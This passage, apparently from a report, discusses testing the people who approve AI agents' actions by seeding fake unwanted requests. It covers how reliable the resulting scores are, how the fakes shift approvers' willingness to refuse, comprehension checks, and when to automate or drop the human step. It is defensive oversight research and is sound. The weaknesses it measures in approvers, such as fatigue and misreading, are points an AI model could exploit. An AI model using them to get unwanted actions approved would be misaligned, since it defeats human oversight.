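Decisions about individuals need far more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, required an average of 125 fakes per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 for scores with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and that required 214. An approver who sees two fakes a week would need about two years to see 214.

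Testing approvers with fake requests also changes how they decide. If ten of 1,000 requests are unwanted and the organisation adds 20 fakes, the prevalence rises from 1% to 2.9%. An approver who considers wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally bad then needs only a third as much evidence to justify a refusal. In a laboratory version of cancer screening, Chen and Howe added enough fakes to raise the prevalence from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people check each image, this led to more correct detections but also more false alarms, with no convincing sign that people had become better at telling the images apart. Fake requests may therefore work mainly by making approvers more willing to refuse, which is useful if wrong approvals do more harm than wrong refusals. The benefit will probably fade if the tests stop, and the miss rate measured during the tests will then be lower than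 the real one.

### Long streaks and what approvers understood

Seeded tests can't show what got through in real work. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect long runs of approvals by a single reviewer, and showing reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, next to the defects found later. A long run proves little by itself, because if 1% of requests are unwanted, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still has a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row. But long runs are worth inspecting, provided that the second person judges the requests without assuming that the first was right.

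The organisation should also check whether people understood what they approved. The system could occasionally follow an answer with a question that software can mark, such as "Whose branches will this delete?" Hossain and colleagues' participants answered 57.1% of such comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 81.7% with the consequence display. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for job tests that permit AI, in which candidates' understanding is tested with the AI switched off.

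These answers help to explain why someone approved a request they should have refused. A reviewer who can't say whose branches were on the list either didn't read the request or didn't understand it. If they can say, they may not have known that the deletion was against the rules, or may not have cared, and a clearer display won't fix either problem.

### What the results should change

If approvers can't tell which requests to reject and don't understand what they are being asked to approve, the organisation has reason to redesign the request. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the relevant information is available to overseers and whether they can notice it, and retraining people can't fix a lack of information. If approvers do well early in the day but badly after 50 requests, the organisation should send them fewer.

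An organisation can estimate how much time it would save by having automated checks clear harmless actions. If ten of 1,000 requests are unwanted, people who make errors at the rates Hossain and colleagues found with the consequence display will refuse about 18 wanted actions for each unwanted one they stop. If each mistaken refusal wastes five minutes and each request takes 33 seconds to read, stopping one unwanted action takes about two and three-quarter hours. That is little time to spend protecting a customer database, but far too much to spend preventing a misnamed file. If automated checks cleared enough harmless actions that 10% of the remaining requests were unwanted, the time would fall to about 16 minutes, assuming that people's error rates stayed the same.

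However, an average can hide a disastrous mistake. Peh and colleagues capped a candidate's score after a serious failure instead of only deducting points. Similarly, an organisation could judge its approval process inadequate, whatever the average score, if approvers let through a fake request to delete live customer data.

If people still can't tell wanted from unwanted actions after the organisation has redesigned its approval requests and reduced their number, it should remove the human step wherever the law allows. Anthropic did this by default after its own test. The organisation can then let the action run, block it, take away the agent's permission, or delay the action so that someone can cancel it.

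Somebody also has to make sure the changes happen. Grover found that the US agency responsible for airport screening didn't track whether airports had acted on the recommendations from its covert tests.
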